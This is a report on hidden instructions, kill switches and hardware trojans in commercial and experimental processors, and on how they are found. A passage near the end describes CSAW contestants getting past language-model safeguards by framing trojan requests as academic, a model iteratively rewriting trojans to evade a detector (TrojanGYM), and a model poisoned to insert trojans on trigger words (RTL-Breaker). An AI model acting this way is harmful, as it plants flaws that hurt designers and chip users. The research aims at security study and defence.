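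Only a new chip design could remove the weakness, but the owner can disconnect the debug port or restrict access to it. Skorobogatov wrote that companies using the chips in critical systems had contacted the researchers, who developed protections that made an attack slower and more expensive. Microsemi had already licensed defences against power analysis for its next generation of chips, and Microsemi (2013) lists them among the features of its later chips. These defences make it harder for an outsider to extract a key, but they do not stop a manufacturer from using one it already has.

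## Undocumented instructions and settings in commercial processors

The ProASIC3 receives hidden commands through its debug port, which many products leave unconnected. A computer's main processor is easier to reach, because any program it runs can contain machine instructions that the manual does not list. Some of these instructions freeze the processor, and others give an ordinary program control of the whole machine. Most work only on particular models.

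### The Pentium bug of 1997

In November 1997, word spread online that a single instruction could freeze Intel's Pentium processor. Programmers called it the F00F bug because the instruction begins with F0 0F in hexadecimal. The instruction needed no special privileges, so anyone with an account on a shared computer could freeze it for all users.

The instruction compares a value inside the processor with a value in memory and, if they match, writes a new value to that memory. Programmers can add a lock, which keeps other processors away from the memory until the operation ends. The faulty version specifies a register where a memory location should be. A Pentium should have rejected this as invalid and looked up the operating system's routine for handling invalid instructions, but it did this lookup as a locked read. The chip allows no other memory access between a locked read and the matching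 locked write, and because no write followed, the machine froze until someone reset it.

The freeze did no permanent damage, though users could lose unsaved work. Intel stated in its list of known Pentium errors that it knew of no commercial software that produced the sequence. The older i486 and the newer Pentium Pro and Pentium II did not have the fault.

Owners could protect themselves without replacing the chip. Intel proposed that operating systems rearrange the table of error-handling routines to put the relevant part on a memory page marked as absent or read-only. The lookup then caused a different error, a page fault, and the extra memory accesses released the lock. The operating system could recognise the cause and treat the instruction as invalid. Other programmers found that stopping the processor from caching that page was enough. Operating system vendors shipped workarounds,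 and Intel corrected the circuit in a later revision of the chip.

### Searching for hidden x86 instructions

Twenty years later, Christopher Domas, a security researcher at the Battelle Memorial Institute in the US, built a tool to search for such instructions systematically. As Domas (2017) explains in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, an x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^15 (about 1.3 × 10^36) possible 15-byte strings. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^19 years. Random sampling would cover almost none of them, and a search based on the manuals would miss the undocumented instructions.

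Many bytes in a long instruction are constants, such as a memory address or a number to add, and changing them does not produce a different instruction. Domas's tool, sandsifter, skips most of these variations by measuring how many bytes the processor treats as one instruction.

The tool starts by running 15 zero bytes and finds that the processor has used only the first two. It then raises the second byte by one and runs the string again. If the instruction's length changes, or the processor reports a different error, the tool moves to the last byte of the new instruction and counts upwards there. Once it has tried all 256 values of a byte, it resets that byte to zero and moves one byte to the left. The tool never varies two bytes of a four-byte constant together, so it tries roughly 1,000 values for the constant instead of 4.3 billion. This reduces the whole search to about 100 million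 candidates, and it takes about a day.

The method depends on measuring the length of undocumented instructions. Domas placed each candidate across the boundary between two pages of memory, with only its first byte on an executable page. If the processor needed another byte, it tried to fetch one from the non-executable page and reported a page fault at the boundary. The tool then moved the candidate back by one byte and tried again. When that fault disappeared, the number of bytes on the executable page was the instruction's length.

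The errors also show whether an instruction exists. A processor reports an undefined instruction when the bytes match no instruction it has, and a different error when they match one that only the kernel may use. An ordinary program can therefore discover privileged instructions without being able to run them.

Sandsifter compares each result with the output of a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions. Programmers write disassemblers from the published manuals, so if a processor accepts bytes that the disassembler does not recognise, those bytes are probably an undocumented instruction.

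The white paper lists nine processors: three from Intel, two from AMD, two from VIA, one from Transmeta and one that Domas did not name. His slides for the talk mention eight systems. He found undocumented instructions in chips from all the major manufacturers, but many looked harmless. On an Intel Core i7, several seemed to duplicate documented instructions. Intel added others to its manuals only in December 2016, years after it started selling chips that ran them, and described them as reserved instructions that do nothing. According to Domas's slides, researchers had worked out what some of the hidden instructions did, but there was no record of others.

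The search also exposed errors in other companies' software. Nearly every disassembler Domas tried misread the length of one kind of jump instruction on Intel chips in 64-bit mode. He used this error to write a program that looked harmless in an emulator (software that imitates a processor) but ran different code on a real chip. An investigator searching a suspicious program for a hidden command could therefore miss the instruction that triggers it.

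Sandsifter normally sets the general registers to zero before each test and varies constants only one byte at a time, so it would miss a kill switch with a trigger like Luu's secret pair of values. It would also miss a hidden effect added to a documented instruction, as long as the instruction's length and errors looked normal. A clean scan therefore shows only that the chip has no easily triggered extra instructions. Speed is less of an obstacle than in 2017, since *Speculating the entire x86-64 Instruction Set In Seconds with This One Weird Trick* (2021) describes a much faster way to map the instruction set.

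### The instruction that Domas withheld

A single malformed instruction from an ordinary program appeared to lock the unnamed processor entirely. Domas tested it on two versions of the Windows kernel and three of the Linux kernel to rule out a software bug, and got the same result each time. He also monitored the kernel through a serial connection, which seemed to confirm the lock-up. In his slides, he calls it the first such attack found since the Pentium bug.

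Domas did not publish the instruction, the chip's model or the name of its manufacturer. He wrote that the manufacturer had not had enough time to respond, and that he would update the paper once it had. In the slides, he said he hoped to release the details within a month. According to the abstract of his 2018 talk, *Continuing to Break the x86 Instruction Set*, the instruction affected "some x86 processors" and the talk would give "all the gory details".

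The 2017 paper therefore gave outsiders no way to repeat the test. Domas did give a live demonstration. His tool also found the F00F bug on an old Pentium without help, which is good evidence that it can detect instructions of this type.

### Full control of the VIA C3

VIA's C3 processors, from the early 2000s, went into cash registers, cash machines, medical equipment and industrial controllers, as well as some ordinary computers. In 2018, Domas showed that some of them contained a hidden way for an ordinary program to take over the kernel.

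Domas started from patents because he could not find a developer manual. According to *GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018), one patent described internal control registers that could let an ordinary program bypass the processor's security checks. Other patents described a second processing core, with its own instruction set, beside the x86 core. Domas guessed that the C3 had such a core, that one bit in a control register enabled it, and that an extra x86 instruction then started it.

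His test machine had about 1,300 of these control registers. Registers with similar functions take similar times to read, so Domas used timing to pick out 43 that seemed unique. Each holds 64 bits, which left 2,752 bits to check. A full sandsifter scan for every bit would have taken more than seven years. Instead, he changed the bits one at a time and recorded which ones left the machine stable, while a second computer switched its power off and on after each crash. This took about a week and hundreds of restarts. He then turned on all the harmless bits together and ran a single scan, which found exactly one new instruction. Knowing the instruction, he could quickly find the bit that enabled it.

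To learn how to program the hidden core, Domas set up seven old C3 computers to send it random instructions and record what changed in the registers and memory. After three weeks he had 15 gigabytes of logs and had worked out enough of the instruction set to write a short program for the core. The program changed the kernel's record of who was running it, which gave an ordinary user full administrator rights.

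On most C3 chips, someone with kernel access would first have to enable the hidden core. On chips with the Samuel 2 version of the design, it was already enabled, so any program could take control of the machine at any time, and antivirus software and other protections would not have stopped it. Many of the random instructions also locked the processor, so the hidden core could be used to stop the chip as well as take it over.

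Critics answered that VIA had documented the feature. Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* reported that Domas accepted this but argued that leaving the feature on by default made tampering easier. VIA had not yet commented. The documentation was incomplete. A developer proposing an addition to the disassembler Zydis wrote in *The VIA ALTINST instruction* that the second-to-last page of VIA's Samuel 2 datasheet lists the instruction that starts the core, but that the instruction set it switches to is undocumented. A customer could learn from the datasheet that the chip had a second instruction set, but would still have had to work out most of it, as Domas did.

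In his notes to the published code, *project:rosenbridge*, Domas wrote that he believed VIA had built the feature in good faith for makers of embedded systems and had left it on by accident in some early chips. If so, it is hard to place among the usual kinds of backdoor because it was both deliberate and a mistake, but the risk to the chip's owner was the same whatever VIA intended.

According to the notes, later VIA generations no longer have the core. The notes also include a script that turns the core off early in start-up, although an attacker who already controls the kernel can turn it back on. Domas told his audience that such backdoors "probably exist elsewhere", according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs*. His suspicion was reasonable, though the C3 finding is evidence about only one family of old processors.

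### RISC-V chips that ordinary programs can halt

In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German information security research centre, announced that they had used a tool called RISCVuzz to find serious flaws in RISC-V processors from T-Head, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) describes the work and covers a wider set of chips.

Most commercial RISC-V processors have secret designs, so the researchers could not check them against source code. Instead, they compared the chips with one another, because a standard instruction should give the same result on every chip that supports it. A server generated short random sequences, usually of three instructions, and sent them to several processors. Each processor ran them in an ordinary Linux program and returned the contents of its registers and any changes to memory. The server recorded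 every sequence that gave different results on different chips or crashed one of them.

The 32 bits of a standard RISC-V instruction allow 4.3 billion patterns, far fewer than on x86. About 14.5 per cent of the RISC-V patterns have no published meaning, and the tool could search these separately. Among the documented instructions, it favoured rare ones, on the theory that manufacturers test them less. The researchers identified the rare ones by counting 1.36 billion instructions in more than 84,000 software packages.

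Running on real chips made the search fast. The quickest processor in a speed test handled about 59,000 instructions a second, while a leading tool that simulates the chip's circuits managed 110 a second on one T-Head design and 26 on another. The researchers tested eight processor models from T-Head, SiFive and SpacemiT and found that ordinary programs could halt three of them:

| Processor | What halted it | Search time | Owner's defence |
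|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head C906 | A short sequence that includes one of T-Head's own added instructions | Under 2 minutes | None found |
| T-Head C908 | An invalid variant of a vector instruction | Under 15 minutes | Turn off vector instructions |
| SpacemiT X60 | An invalid instruction similar to a vector instruction | Under 50 minutes | Turn off vector instructions |

Vector instructions process many numbers at once. No command in the table is a general RISC-V "stop" instruction. The C906 command uses an instruction from an extension that T-Head designed, and it halts the processor only when particular instructions follow it and use the same register. Thirteen other instructions from that extension had the same fault.

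Thomas and colleagues also triggered the halts from inside a Docker container, a common way to isolate programs that share an operating system. On a server that runs containers for several customers, one customer could stop the processor for all of them. The researchers expected the C906 sequence to work from a virtual machine too, but could not test this because no software for running virtual machines supported the chips.

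The most serious flaw, which the researchers named GhostWrite, is in T-Head's C910 and C920. A faulty vector instruction treats an address as a location in physical memory and doesn't check whether the program may write there. The researchers used it to overwrite part of the kernel and gain administrator rights in less than a second, with no failures on three boards. They could also change code that runs below the operating system at start-up and control devices attached to the chip. An attacker with this access can shut down the computer, but can also do many things that are harder to notice.

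The evidence suggests that these faults were mistakes. The C906 is one of the few chips whose manufacturer has published its design, and the published design contains the halting fault. A company that wanted a secret switch would have had little reason to publish it. Two unrelated companies also made similar errors near the vector instructions. Thomas and colleagues suggest that vendors' own extensions often contain bugs because existing tests concentrate on the official standard and on valid instructions. On SiFive's P550, they found nearly 42 million undocumented instruction patterns, which seem to be accidental duplicates of ordinary ones.

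A published design can mislead buyers if it omits part of the chip. T-Head released a design for the C910 without the vector unit that contains the GhostWrite flaw, so an auditor who read every line of it would not have found the flaw in the chips on sale.

The flaws are hard to repair because these processors cannot load microcode patches as x86 chips can. Turning off vector instructions stops GhostWrite and two of the three halts, and Linux does this on the GhostWrite chips from version 6.14. It also slows software. In the researchers' tests, copying memory became up to 33 per cent slower on the C910 and up to 77 per cent slower on the C908. There is no working way to turn off T-Head's own extension on the C906. T-Head's documentation describes a control bit for the extension but lists the result of clearing it as undefined, and the researchers could not clear the bit even from within the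 kernel.

### AMD's debugger and Intel's Management Engine

Manufacturers also keep some features secret on purpose. In 2010, a hacker known as Czernobyl revealed that AMD had built a hidden debugger into its processors for about a decade, starting with the Athlon XP. The Register's *'Super-secret' debugger discovered in AMD CPUs* reported that the debugger offered far more than the standard x86 debugging functions. For example, engineers could make the chip pause a program when a chosen condition occurred.

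To use the debugger, a program had to place a fixed password in one of the processor's registers. Czernobyl found the 32-bit password by trying one value after another. There are 4.3 billion possible values, and trying them all at a million attempts a second takes a little over an hour. The Register assumed that AMD used the debugger during development and meant to turn it off before shipping. It reported no way to use the debugger to disable a chip, and welcomed it as a new tool for people who study processors.

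Intel's secret setting turns off the Management Engine, not the main processor. The Management Engine is a small separate processor in many Intel computers. It sits in a companion chip and handles much of the data moving between the main processor and other devices. It runs its own firmware, which Intel signs and does not explain in detail. In May 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in software running on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, then demanded a way for owners to disable the Management Engine.

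A few months later, three researchers at the Moscow company Positive Technologies found one. In Intel's configuration files, they noticed a field with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable", according to Security Affairs' *Experts found an undocumented Kill Switch in Intel Management Engine*. Setting this one-bit field to 1 switches off version 11 of the Management Engine. Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* explains that the engine stops only after it has helped initialise the hardware and the main processor has started. The computer then continues to work.

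High Assurance Platform was a security programme of the US National Security Agency. Intel told The Register (*Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*) that computer manufacturers had asked for the change because one of their customers was evaluating the programme. Intel said it had done only limited testing of the setting, which was "not an officially supported configuration". Positive Technologies considered the government's interest normal, since an agency with sensitive computers would want to remove a possible way into them.

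The name "kill switch" is misleading because the setting leaves the computer usable and part of its helper processor running. An owner uses it to protect the computer from that processor. On the mailing list of coreboot, an open start-up firmware project, Pearson (2017) objected in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* that the Management Engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that attackers could still break into what remained.

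The Management Engine is a more plausible route for remote disabling than its off switch. ME Cleaner's developers, whose unofficial tool removes part of the engine's firmware, say the engine has full access to the computer's network and memory. A command sent to the engine might work without a program on the main processor. None of these sources reports that Intel has built such a command.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

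The patent that Domas found gives two reasons why manufacturers do not document some control registers. Access to them could let users bypass security, and it could reveal information that designers "wish to keep proprietary". The commercial reason makes sense, because a debugging interface shows a competitor how the chip works inside. The security reason is weaker, because determined individuals eventually found both AMD's password and VIA's hidden core, though these had stayed in chips for years without much public attention. In VIA's case, the patents helped them. Companies publish patents to protect their inventions, so a feature left out of the manual can still be described in a public patent.

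A manufacturer may also leave a feature out of the manual to avoid having to support it. Once Intel documents a setting, customers expect it to work on every computer and in every later version. Intel's limited testing of the Management Engine setting is consistent with this explanation, though Intel may also have wanted to serve a government customer discreetly. Either way, the US government had access to a protection that other owners had been asking for. Such secrecy gives buyers in other countries good reason to be suspicious, even when the hidden feature is harmless.

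Researchers keep secrets for a different reason, and normally for a limited time. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and waits before publishing, to allow time for a fix. Domas did this with his unnamed processor. The CISPA researchers told T-Head in February 2024, and in April they told Scaleway, a cloud company that had begun renting out C910 computers. They published their findings that summer, although CISPA reported that no updates were available for any of the three T-Head flaws it had announced.

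Chips already sold could be fixed only by turning off functions, and waiting longer to publish would not have changed that. After publication, owners knew about the risk and cloud companies could act, but attackers also knew where to look. Michael Schwarz, one of the CISPA researchers, argued that publishing flaws stops other developers from copying them into new processors. That argument is strong for RISC-V, where companies share and reuse designs.

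Outsiders cannot easily tell these kinds of silence apart. While a manufacturer is preparing a fix, an undisclosed halting instruction looks the same as one the manufacturer intends to keep, and outsiders learn which it was only from the later publication.

### Halting a computer from outside

As with Luu's rare-instruction trigger, somebody has to run these halting instructions on the target. An attacker could break into the computer first, hide the instruction in software that the owner installs, or rent space on a shared server. A manufacturer could put it in a driver, but a driver usually runs with kernel privileges and can already stop the machine by ordinary means, so a secret instruction would add little except concealment. It would be more useful to somebody who can run only an ordinary program, who is more likely to be a malicious user than a manufacturer or a government.

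As with Nvidia's GPUs, the sender also has to know the processor model. The faulty instruction behind GhostWrite causes an error on the C906 if it receives an illegal address, but the C910 accepts the address.

The processors run the halting instructions without checking who is using them. AMD's debugger required a password, but it was the same on every chip. T-Head's flaws took only minutes to find with the right tool.

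The processor stops at once, before the operating system can react, but the halt doesn't last. A restart brought the Pentium back undamaged, and an owner can usually recover from the other halts in the same way. An attacker could make the instruction run at every start, but the owner could then start the computer from a clean disk and remove it. The flaws that give full control are more dangerous because someone who used GhostWrite or VIA's hidden core could go on to alter stored software, and perhaps firmware, which a restart would not repair. Thomas et al. and Domas demonstrated the control, but not lasting damage of this kind.

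Owners can often block a hidden command once they know about it. The Pentium needed only a change to the operating system, and disabling vector instructions removes most of the RISC-V flaws. The C906 is the exception, and its owners have to keep untrusted programs off the machine. That is difficult for a company that rents out servers, but it may require no change for an owner who runs only their own software.

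## Experiments in planting and detecting malicious circuits

The halting faults in Intel's and T-Head's processors appear to be accidents. To learn what a deliberately hidden circuit could do and whether anyone would notice it, researchers have built their own. Two university teams added backdoors to working processors, and each backdoor made up less than 0.1 per cent of the chip. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such circuits. Comparing the chip with its original design files works much better, as long as the files do not already contain the backdoor.

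### A processor with a hidden login

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) describes two malicious versions of the Leon3, an open-source processor. The University of Illinois team edited the source code that defines the circuit and loaded the result onto an FPGA instead of manufacturing a chip. The altered processor ran Linux on a board with ordinary network and USB connections.

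The original processor had 1,787,958 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. The first malicious version added 959 gates, or 0.05 per cent, and 68 lines to the roughly 11,200 lines of source code. The extra circuit checked the data passing through the processor for a preset sequence of bytes. When the sequence appeared, the processor stopped blocking ordinary programs from the kernel's memory. A program could then find its own record there and give itself administrator rights.

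The second version added 1,341 gates and did not need a program on the target computer. The attacker sent the computer an unsolicited network packet. An operating system has to read such a packet before discarding it, so the contents passed through the processor. The hidden circuit detected the trigger and stored the rest of the packet as secret firmware in a reserved part of the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. The operating system then discarded the packet as usual. When someone tried to log in with the password "letmein", the firmware let them into any account and removed itself.

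This design largely solves the problem of reaching the processor, because no program on the computer has to accept the packet. The attacker can also send different firmware later, and could presumably use it to halt the machine. But a firewall that discards the packet before it reaches the computer would protect the processor, as would a closed hall with no network.

The break-in was hard to notice from the computer's speed. The test programs ran an average of 1.32 per cent slower when an attacker who already knew the administrator's password stole a file, and 1.34 per cent slower when the attacker used the hidden login instead. Keeping the secret firmware active all the time slowed the computer by 13 per cent, which an attentive owner might notice.

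King and colleagues considered simple sabotage, such as making a chip fail after two years, easy by comparison. A basic stop command needs only a circuit that detects the trigger and a connection to something the processor cannot run without, so it might take fewer gates than the hidden login. A switch that checks a digital signature would need more gates, unless it could reuse the circuits that already check the chip's firmware.

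The Illinois team had the processor's source code and could change any part of the design. A factory that receives a finished design can change much less.

### A trigger that stores charge

Most chip companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The foundry receives a layout file that gives the shape and position of every component. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), from the University of Michigan, examines how a malicious foundry could attack a chip. The researchers assumed that the foundry could not enlarge the chip or move its parts, and did not know which tests the customer would run. It could only alter existing circuits or add new ones in the gaps.

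A digital trigger that counts events takes up a lot of space, so A2 counts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A little charge flows into the capacitor each time a particular wire in the processor switches between 0 and 1, and charge constantly leaks out. In normal use the wire switches so rarely that the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to set off the trigger makes the wire switch rapidly, so charge builds up faster than it leaks. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit changes one stored bit. In the experiment, this bit recorded whether the running program had the kernel's privileges.

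The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a processor chip of 2.1 square millimetres. The team's digital version of the same attack needed 91 cells, the standard building blocks of a chip, and about 30 times the area. The analogue version needed as little as one extra gate among roughly 100,000.

The Michigan team had real chips made because no available software could simulate both the slow build-up of charge and a whole processor running a program. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at each of six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. The trigger fired after the wire went through an average of only 7 to 14 rapid cycles, depending on the version of the trigger and the speed of switching. Five ordinary programs from different fields of use never set it off.

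Five programs are a small sample of what a processor runs over its life, but the wire switched so rarely in normal use that the researchers had trouble writing a program that switched it fast enough. Variation between chips is a more practical weakness. With one version of the trigger, two of the ten chips did not respond at the slowest switching rate tested. A foundry that made the trigger stricter to hide it better would risk it failing on some chips.

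Measuring a chip's power use or speed would probably not reveal A2. Fingerprinting, one such method, compares a suspect chip with a trusted one. Its inventors said a malicious part had to make up at least 0.01 per cent of the circuit to be detected, and A2 is far smaller than that. It delayed the signal on its wire by 1.2 picoseconds, while the processor's clock ticked about every 4,000 picoseconds. In simulation A2 used at most half a microwatt, while the whole chip used 16 to 24 milliwatts when running programs.

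The target was much simpler than a modern processor, and the researchers knew what each wire did because they had prepared the layout themselves. A foundry would have to work this out from the layout. Yang and colleagues expected that to be feasible, and thought the attack would be even harder to detect in the processors used in PCs. However, they noted that large processors contain several copies of the same unit, so the trigger program might run on a copy that the attacker had not tapped. This problem would be greater in an AI processor, which has thousands of similar units.

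As a kill switch, A2 would have the same weaknesses as the halting instructions in commercial processors, because it needs a program running on the target and does not check who runs that program. The researchers used A2 to gain privileges and did not try to stop the processor.

A chip company can make such an attack harder by filling every gap in the layout, but that leaves less room for wiring, and the foundry could still replace any filler that has no function. The company could also have a trusted factory add part of the wiring, at considerable cost. Yang and colleagues preferred to have trusted circuits monitor the rest of the chip while it runs. In 2018, other researchers built a monitor of this kind into a test processor containing an analogue trojan, and it raised an alarm when protected signals switched abnormally. A buyer cannot add such a monitor to a finished chip.

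### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Factories test a chip by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. Suppose a hidden circuit responds to just one 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.84 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

At this length, a thousand identical chips could share the work and finish in seven months. An AI processor that could try 10 trillion values a second would finish alone in about three weeks. But an attacker can easily lengthen the trigger. Each additional bit takes only a few gates and doubles the tester's work, so with a 128-bit trigger the same AI processor would need about 10^18 years.

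These figures also apply only if the tester knows where to put the values. The trigger could be a number in one register, a pair of numbers in two successive instructions, or a rate of switching, as in A2. King and colleagues calculated that a modest processor with 16 registers and two small caches has at least 2^655,872 possible internal states. A test programme can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

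The tester must also notice when a malicious circuit has been triggered. A test that triggered A2 by chance could still pass, because most programs run identically whether or not they have the kernel's privileges, though the effect of a stop command would be obvious.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trojan by concentrating on rare events instead of trying inputs in order. *COVERT* (2026) applies a statistical version of this approach to off-the-shelf hardware, trying to cause events inside the processor that might set off a trojan. This could expose a trigger that depends on an unusual but simple event, but it is unlikely to find one that depends on an exact secret number.

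### Language models as saboteurs and inspectors

Hiding a circuit in a design's source code takes someone who understands that design. New York University (NYU) ran a competition at CSAW, its annual student cybersecurity event, to see whether generative AI could do much of this work. Under the 2023 rules in CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge*, each team chose an open-source chip design and used a model such as ChatGPT to insert a vulnerability. Design software had to be able to turn the altered code into a circuit, and the team had to demonstrate the vulnerability's effect, at least in simulation. Judges gave points for severity, stealth, the usefulness of the original design and how much of the work the model did. Teams also had to submit all their prompts and the model's replies.

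Blocklove, Pearce and Karri analysed two years of the competition in *Lowering the Bar* (2025). Some teams had a model explain the design, suggest where to hide a trojan and write fairly simple malicious code. The most effective entries were automated tools that found a suitable place and inserted a trojan with almost no human help, according to *Hammond Pearce*, NYU Tandon's page about one of the researchers. The trojans gave access to protected memory, leaked encryption keys or acted as simple kill switches, crashing the system under particular conditions.

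Two undergraduate teams that knew little about chip design or security produced flaws of medium to high severity. The models' safeguards did not stop the participants for long. One winning team got working trojans by presenting its requests as academic exercises.

The published results give no success rate, because NYU Tandon describes entries that worked but not how many teams took part or failed. The rules required every team to use AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much the models helped. Some of the successful participants were not beginners. According to CSAW's 2023 winners' list, all three members of the second-placed team also belonged to the team that won that year's contest on logic locking, a way of protecting chip designs.

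The competition also did not test the later steps of an attack. The teams altered public designs on their own computers, while a saboteur in a company would have to get the change past colleagues and the company's checks. One 2023 prize was a free place on a shared manufacturing run, but the judges did not require a working chip. On the other hand, the participants used models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far better at writing and analysing code. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) gave all participants the same task, which would make it easier to calculate a success rate from the results. Participants had to add trojans to an encryption circuit at three levels of difficulty, and automatic checks tested whether the circuit still did its normal job.

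Inspectors can also use AI. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) surveys work on both attack and defence. One detector, TrojanLoC, reads a design's source code and scored 99 per cent at identifying altered modules, on a measure that combines missed trojans and false alarms. But detectors do worse when the attacker can adapt. In *TrojanGYM* (2026), a language model inserts a trojan, receives a detector's rating of how suspicious it is, and repeatedly rewrites it to evade the detector. Knechtel and colleagues report that this worked 83 per cent of the time.

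*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a machine-learning detector missed every usable trojan that three language models produced. These studies used different detectors, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a detector's high score on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how well it will do against someone who can practise on it.

Language models could also plant a trojan without the designer's knowledge. Knechtel and colleagues describe RTL-Breaker, an experiment in which researchers poisoned a model's training data. When a user's request contained a chosen word, such as "secure" or "robust", the model designed a circuit that contained a trojan or was needlessly slow. An engineer who trusted the model would then put the flaw into the company's design files.

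### Comparing a chip with its design files

A foundry's customer knows what the finished chip should look like. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps in detecting malicious changes. They used chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller parts. One team made small changes to the design files of finished chips, so that the chips and files differed in 40 places. This imitated a malicious foundry without the expense of making altered chips. The other team, who did not know where the changes were, stripped the chips down to the lowest layers, photographed these with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

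The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. A person can check 500 images by hand, but at the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. Inspecting a large AI processor would therefore require better images or better software.

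These results are more encouraging than Yang and colleagues had expected. They thought visual inspection was very unlikely to find A2, because its extra gate looks almost the same as all the others. That is a serious problem for an inspector who has only the chip, but one who also has the layout file can look for any gate where the file shows a gap, without having to recognise it as malicious. However, Puschner and colleagues did not test A2.

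Some trojans add no gates or wires. A foundry can change the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts, so that part of an existing circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. Inspectors can find such changes by removing more of the chip's layers, but this costs an estimated 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. Such a trojan is also hard to combine with a complicated trigger, which makes it easier to find in ordinary tests. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how suitable standard cell libraries are for similarly inconspicuous trojans.

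Stripping a chip also destroys it, so the inspection covers only a sample. King and colleagues estimated that reverse engineering one chip costs up to $250,000. If the foundry changed the masks, the templates from which it makes every copy, then every chip has the change and inspecting one is enough. But if the foundry altered only one chip in a hundred, ten random samples would all be unaltered about 90 per cent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The foundry would then have to make two versions of the chip, which costs more and involves more people who might reveal the change.

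X-rays can show the inside of a chip without stripping away its layers. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler et al., 2019) reports X-ray images that show details of 18.9 nanometres in a region about 40 micrometres across. The finest wires in current AI processors are narrower than those details, and a processor of 800 square millimetres has more than 600,000 times the area of that region.

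*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas et al., 2024) reports a resolution fine enough for current chips, but on a sample only a few micrometres across that had to be cut out first. Both teams used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. An inspector could examine a suspicious spot this way, but could not check a whole AI processor or a shipment of them.

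### When the designer adds the switch

Comparing images of a chip with its design files reveals changes made by the foundry, but not a hidden function that the designer put in the files, because the chip then matches them. The Illinois researchers added their function this way, by changing the processor's source code, while A2 was a foundry attack. If a government ordered an AI chip vendor to add a switch, the vendor would be in the same position as the Illinois team, with full knowledge of the design and no need to fit the circuit into leftover gaps.

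Someone would have to find that switch by reading the design. The Illinois login took 117 lines of code, and a commercial AI processor has vastly more code to hide them in, some of it from outside suppliers. The vendor would also have to keep its own staff quiet. Engineers write, review, test and lay out each part of a chip, so several would probably see the circuit, even if only a few knew its purpose.

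An outside auditor would need both the complete source code and images of the finished chip, because a vendor can leave something out of the code, as T-Head did with the C910. Supply-chain audits of licensing circuits would have the same problem.

A foreign buyer normally has neither the code nor the layout. The buyer could strip a chip, reconstruct its circuit and try to work out what each part does. Even finding a circuit that checks a signature and can stop the processor would prove little, since chips use such circuits to reject altered firmware.

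The buyer could instead depend less on any one chip. King and colleagues cite a result from fault-tolerance theory that a system needs 3m + 1 chips to cope with m malicious ones, so tolerating one malicious chip takes four chips in total. This works only if the other chips are sound, but the thousands of identical AI processors in a data centre would all contain the same switch.

A vendor under orders could put the stop function in a signed firmware update instead of changing the circuit, and no image of the chip would show it.

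## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 and the US chip-tracking bill

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" and alleged that the company's chips had hidden functions that let others track them and shut them down remotely. The dispute centred on the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for Chinese data centres to stay within US export limits. Nvidia denied that any of its chips had backdoors or kill switches. At the time, the US Congress was considering a bill to make exported AI chips easier to trace, which was close to becoming law by December 2026.

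### How the dispute began

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, before China's accusation against Nvidia. The bill would require companies to fit advanced AI chips with location verification before exporting them. The House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, among its eight sponsors.

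According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 to China in April and allowed them again in July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chinese regulator made its accusation within weeks of the July decision and demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and a spokesperson repeated the denial. Much of the post argues against "pundits and policymakers" who want kill switches in GPUs. A CPO Magazine article suggested that Reber was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as the Chinese regulator.

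Nvidia's Chinese business has since shrunk. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. It is unclear from these figures how much the accusation harmed Nvidia, because American export rules changed several times in the same period.

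### The evidence China published

*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the Chinese regulator said that "US AI experts" had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator did not name the experts or publish a circuit, a piece of firmware, a trigger or a test result. One of Schneier's readers quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at a consulting firm, who was "skeptical" about the claim because the announcement had so little detail.

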